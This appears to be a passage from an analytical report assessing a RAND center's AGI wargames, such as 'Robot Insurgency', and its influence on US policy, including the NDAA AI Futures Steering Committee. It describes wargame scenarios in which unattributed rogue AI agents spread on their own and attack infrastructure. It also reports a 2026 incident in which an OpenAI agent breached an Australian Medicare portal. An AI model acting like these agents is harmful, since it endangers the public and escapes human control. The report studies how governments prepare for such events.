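Girven gave a more exact figure in the center's newsletter when the Two Moonshots report came out in October 2025. By then, the team had run 52 games in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 players per two-hour game, which fits the format. The team would have had to run games much more often afterward to reach hundreds, unless RAND's larger figure also includes other kinds of simulation.

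These numbers can't be added together. Girven's count of 52 must include the Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency games, and probably some of the economic ones. The five exercises that Cibralic and colleagues used may be among the 26 in the November report. Girven also listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios that later after-action reports would cover, and the Cyber Surprise games would add to the 46.

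The games missing from these reports may still have been worth running. RAND says one purpose of the games is to prepare the people who take part, and a deputy secretary can learn from a game that nobody writes up. But outsiders can't use the unreported games to judge the center's findings.

### How much the findings prove

Players' opinions are good evidence of what some experienced people would worry about in a crisis, but much weaker evidence of what would happen or which response would work.

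The choice of players is one reason for caution. Smith and colleagues invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI policy, and others whom invitees or RAND experts recommended. People who think the subject is overblown are presumably less likely to come. The groups also varied a lot in experience. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth had worked in government. The groups still agreed on a lot despite these differences, which is mildly reassuring.

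They may have agreed because the scenario pushed them toward these conclusions. Its designers made the attack impossible to attribute at first and listed how to respond to that uncertainty as the players' first decision, so it's not surprising that attribution emerged as a central issue. In the scenario, the government is also already considering shutting down digital systems, so the demand for a better way to do it isn't entirely the players' own idea.

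The 1995 cyberwar games offer a rough comparison. Those players had the same trouble identifying an attacker, although their scenario involved a conflict with Iran rather than rogue AI. Attribution looks like a general problem of cyberattacks that AI might make worse. But the earlier players broadly agreed that drastic steps such as shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defense, and some doubted that a shutdown was even possible. The later groups all wanted shutdowns. Each group may have been reacting to the options in front of it, or robots that kill people may call for a different response. We can't tell from the games, because the center didn't run a version in which only that detail changed.

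Smith and colleagues call their report an "initial view" and say its list of capabilities includes only those that came up in these games. They are waiting to judge which policies are best until they have run a single scenario enough times to look for trends. They also suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly attribute the attack, or whose infrastructure is better protected. This would be an improvement, because if players who knew the attacker's identity still made poor or contradictory choices, the government would have less reason to spend heavily on attribution.

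Girven likewise says that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", but he also describes the games as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under uncertainty. The games do provide such evidence, but it is limited because the players have two hours and nothing at stake, and the scenario's designers decide which parts of the conversation matter.

RAND's public summaries aren't always so careful. RAND's headline finding for Sytsma and coauthors' report is that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government has. That could be true, but 26 discussions of scenarios built around severe disruption can only show that the players found it believable.

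In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes a similar habit in cybersecurity debates, where people have treated invented catastrophes as evidence of a threat because serious people took them seriously. His target is AI companies that rehearse for a major attack, not RAND. He also objects to the assumptions that the public will panic and that Washington will act only after a disaster. The assumption about Washington is close to the center's reason for running games. An official who accepts it too readily might put off rules that could prevent the disaster.

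Exercises run by another part of RAND provide a partial check on the center's results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that used the Day After method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use a government-backed AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. A rival then releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so the government loses the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

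These officials also found that they couldn't assess an AI system without relying on the company that made it, much as the Two Moonshots players had. They wanted independent technical expertise and clear thresholds for when an incident becomes a national crisis. Because similar results came from different countries and scenarios, they support the case for government expertise more strongly than a few more runs of the same game would. The results aren't fully independent, since RAND helped design both sets of exercises and used the same format.

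### A real breach in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

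The Medicare breach was a far smaller event than the one in Robot Insurgency, where attacks occur around the world and kill 26 people in one American city alone. The breach also involved an agent from a known company, whereas the game's agents have no known owner and are spreading on their own. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether a robot insurgency is likely or whether a government could stop one.

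It is more informative about readiness. The players in Robot Insurgency knew from the first minute that there had been an attack, and worried about how fast the government could identify the attacker. In Australia, the government went about three months without knowing that anything had happened, and better forensic tools are of little use to officials who don't know there is something to investigate.

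Smith and colleagues note that a government would depend on network owners for information about a rogue AI. Yet none of the capabilities or playbooks they list would require an AI company to report a breach, probably because their scenario begins after the damage is obvious. The European officials came closer to addressing the problem Australia actually had. They wanted developers to inform governments regularly, and suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage.

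## What influence in Washington can be shown

The center writes for government officials, and they clearly hear its ideas. The evidence that a law, strategy or government office has used those ideas is circumstantial, and no public evidence shows that anyone in government has made a different decision because of them.

### Who has listened

The clearest case of access is Mitre's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on March 25, 2025. The committee's official record, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), shows that the hearing lasted just under an hour and that two of the subcommittee's nine members attended: Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs it, and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, its senior Democrat. The other two witnesses worked for Scale AI and Cohere, which sell AI to governments.

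Rounds said that the United States couldn't slow down without being overtaken, and asked Mitre how it could keep the dangers in mind anyway. Mitre agreed about staying ahead and made three recommendations:

- Officials should understand the current state of the technology, since private companies are the ones developing it.
- The government should look for military uses and let operators experiment with the systems.
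- It should plan for contingencies, such as losing control of an AI or being surprised by a Chinese breakthrough.

Later in the hearing, Mitre said the Pentagon's main shortcoming was that it didn't anticipate where AI might be in a few years. He also said the Pentagon had no structured way to exchange information with AI companies, especially in classified settings. When Rosen asked about guardrails, he favored testing what models can do but left the question of regulation to the government. In his written testimony, he proposed the five hard problems as a test for the next National Defense Strategy and noted that the opinions were his own, not RAND's.

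The Washington Times (2025) led its report on the hearing with Mitre's warning about wonder weapons. *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2025), a report for a cybersecurity trade publication, highlighted options for legislation, including new acquisition rules and an "implementation-first" approach, a phrase from the Scale AI witness. The companies had an advantage here because a senator can put a procurement change into a bill more easily than a warning about a technology that may not exist for years.

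In June 2025 Mitre gave a talk on the same five problems to the speaker series of Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon program that connects outside experts with people working on defense. According to SMA's summary, he conceded that no AGI wonder weapon yet existed. The summary doesn't include attendance or describe any follow-up. Mitre and Predd also held a webinar in February 2026 on what policymakers need to know, but anyone could watch it, so it is weak evidence of access to policymakers.

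The games probably reach more officials than the talks do, though the public counts are vague. The Robot Insurgency report, for instance, counts current and former officials together, and former officials can't act on what they learned from the game. The center's leaders also have contacts from their years at the Pentagon and the State Department. They have very likely used these contacts, but their old jobs show only that they had the opportunity.

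A web search found no testimony by the center's staff in 2026, only Mitre's appearance in 2025. The search was not exhaustive, and private briefings often leave no public record.

### A law that resembles Mitre's advice

A Pentagon committee on advanced AI is the best candidate for an example of the center's influence. On July 31, 2025, four months after he chaired the hearing, Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2604*, 2025). Congress included a revised version in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, and renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its co-chairs are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

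The final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), differs from the bill in ways that affect the comparison with Mitre.

| Subject | Mitre's testimony | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | Anticipate AI two to five years out | Analyze AI's current trajectory toward AGI | Forecast AI's path over several time horizons |
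| Rivals | Plan for China getting ahead | Assess adversaries' progress and counter their AGI | Much the same, for advanced AI as well as AGI |
| Control | Plan for loss of control and consider kill switches | Set ethical and policy guardrails | Add technical guardrails and assess whether humans can override AI |
| Industry | Create a regular channel to AI companies | Adopt AGI through public-private partnerships | No such duty |

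The law is closer to Mitre's advice on forecasting and human control than the bill was. It also requires a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, which is the kind of planning he said the Pentagon lacked. Congress dropped the bill's definition of AGI without replacing it, so the committee has to prepare for something the law doesn't define. Mitre and Predd think governments can plan without a definition, but legislators may have left it out because they couldn't agree on one.

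The link to RAND is unproven. Neither text cites RAND or mentions the five hard problems. Both direct the committee to study neuromorphic computing (hardware modeled on the brain) and new chip designs, which Mitre did not raise at the hearing, so the drafters presumably took ideas from other people too. Just before the hearing, Rounds had met privately with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, and any of them could have suggested a committee like this.

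Other groups also wanted the provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counts it among five AI policy wins in the act. Members of Congress also had less scholarly sources for the idea of AGI. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and told colleagues that the film's rogue AI army was a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). A reference to AGI in a bill is therefore weak evidence that its sponsor has read anything from RAND.

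More proposals followed for the fiscal 2027 act. A March 2026 list from With Honor (2026), a group that supports veterans in Congress, includes proposals to add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military and to make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI. These proposals suggest that Congress has become more interested in the center's subject, but they don't show why.

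### The defense strategy and the White House

Mitre specifically hoped to influence the National Defense Strategy, and the January 2026 version looks like a disappointment for him. DefenseScoop (2026) found that it uses the word "technology" only once, in a sentence about rebuilding the defense industry that mentions AI as something to adopt. The 2022 strategy referred to technology more than 70 times, and the 2018 one, for which Mitre was executive director, more than 20. With so little about technology in the new strategy, its drafters probably did not work through the five problems, though a word count can't prove that they ignored them. The strategy is also not known to cite RAND's list.

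In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to speed up adoption while ensuring that AI systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable" and that lines of accountability stay clear. Mitre had told the senators much the same thing about weapons that might act against their users' intentions, but the resemblance is too general to show that the White House took up the Initiative's ideas. Almost anyone would want these qualities in a weapon, and a Pentagon directive already required human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons before the Initiative began.

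There is even less evidence that the center influenced Trump's AI task force. In October 2026, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), names several members, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and lists groups that the task force will consult, but doesn't mention RAND. The task force's name isn't evidence of the center's influence either, because the story says Trump has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence". He didn't necessarily mean the vastly superhuman systems that the center's strategists argue about.

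### Whether any decision changed

Even if Mitre inspired the steering committee, he can't be credited with an effect until the committee does something. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by April 1, 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had done so or that the committee had met, though they note that the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members could hand the work to subordinates who do just enough to satisfy Congress.

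Senator Jim Banks has tried to keep the Pentagon's attention on the committee. In March 2026 he wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, about its importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026). He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues argue that one interested senator can matter a lot for an obscure committee. Banks, though, is more interested in China than in the other problems on Mitre and Predd's list.

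The Pentagon's stated policy has moved away from some of the center's advice. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In terms of the center's race model, Hegseth is betting that accelerating adds little danger. Mitre also wanted the military to experiment with AI quickly, so the memo doesn't contradict everything he told the Senate. But the center doesn't seem to have persuaded Hegseth to worry more about the dangers of racing.

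The committee's report, due on January 31, 2027, will be a better test of the center's influence. The law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part. If the report cites the center, or includes a tested plan for responding if people lose control of an AI, the case that the center has real influence will be much stronger. A general promise to monitor AGI would add very little to that case.

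### Donors and Biden's executive order

There is better evidence of RAND shaping AI policy before the Initiative existed. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, about a month before the Initiative began. The order required, among other things, that companies developing powerful AI models tell the government about their training and safety tests.

That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in the section containing those requirements. It connected this to RAND's funding. According to VentureBeat's summary of the story, RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and researcher Jeff Alstott were well-known effective altruists. Members of that movement try to do the most good per dollar or hour, and many consider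 advanced AI a threat to human survival.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charge in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the order and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a month before Biden signed it. The official was Alstott, who ran TASP, which later housed the Initiative.

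Cruz's letter is less reliable about funding. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but Cruz calls it the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), however, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and in 2025 he moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

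RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order but disputes how much it did. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. This is compatible with Politico's account, since Matheny's staff could have done much of the drafting without him, and experts can have a large influence even when policymakers ask for their help. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any influence RAND had on it didn't last.

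Fox News quotes an unnamed former Pentagon official who accuses Matheny of placing people who share his fears about AI in government and at its contractors. It also cites a 2017 speech in which Matheny encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs and said that even fairly junior jobs could carry great influence. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. It said that AI as an existential threat is "not the lens" it uses, and that much of its work supports parts of Trump's AI plan, such as secure data centers and energy for AI.

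The Washington Examiner also reports that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House before he joined RAND, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center. Matheny had founded the center, and Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its funding. The newspaper acknowledges that such ties don't show that donors dictate anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

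None of these accusations is about the AGI center, although it shares a president and several donors with the work that Politico described. If those donors have been using the center to push for regulation, it has done little to help them. Mitre declined to recommend regulation to the Senate and said America should stay at the forefront of AI, and Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would do nothing to slow development. A milder complaint is that RAND would have written much less about AGI without donors who worry about it. That is probably true, and how much it should bother someone depends largely on whether they think AGI deserves the attention.
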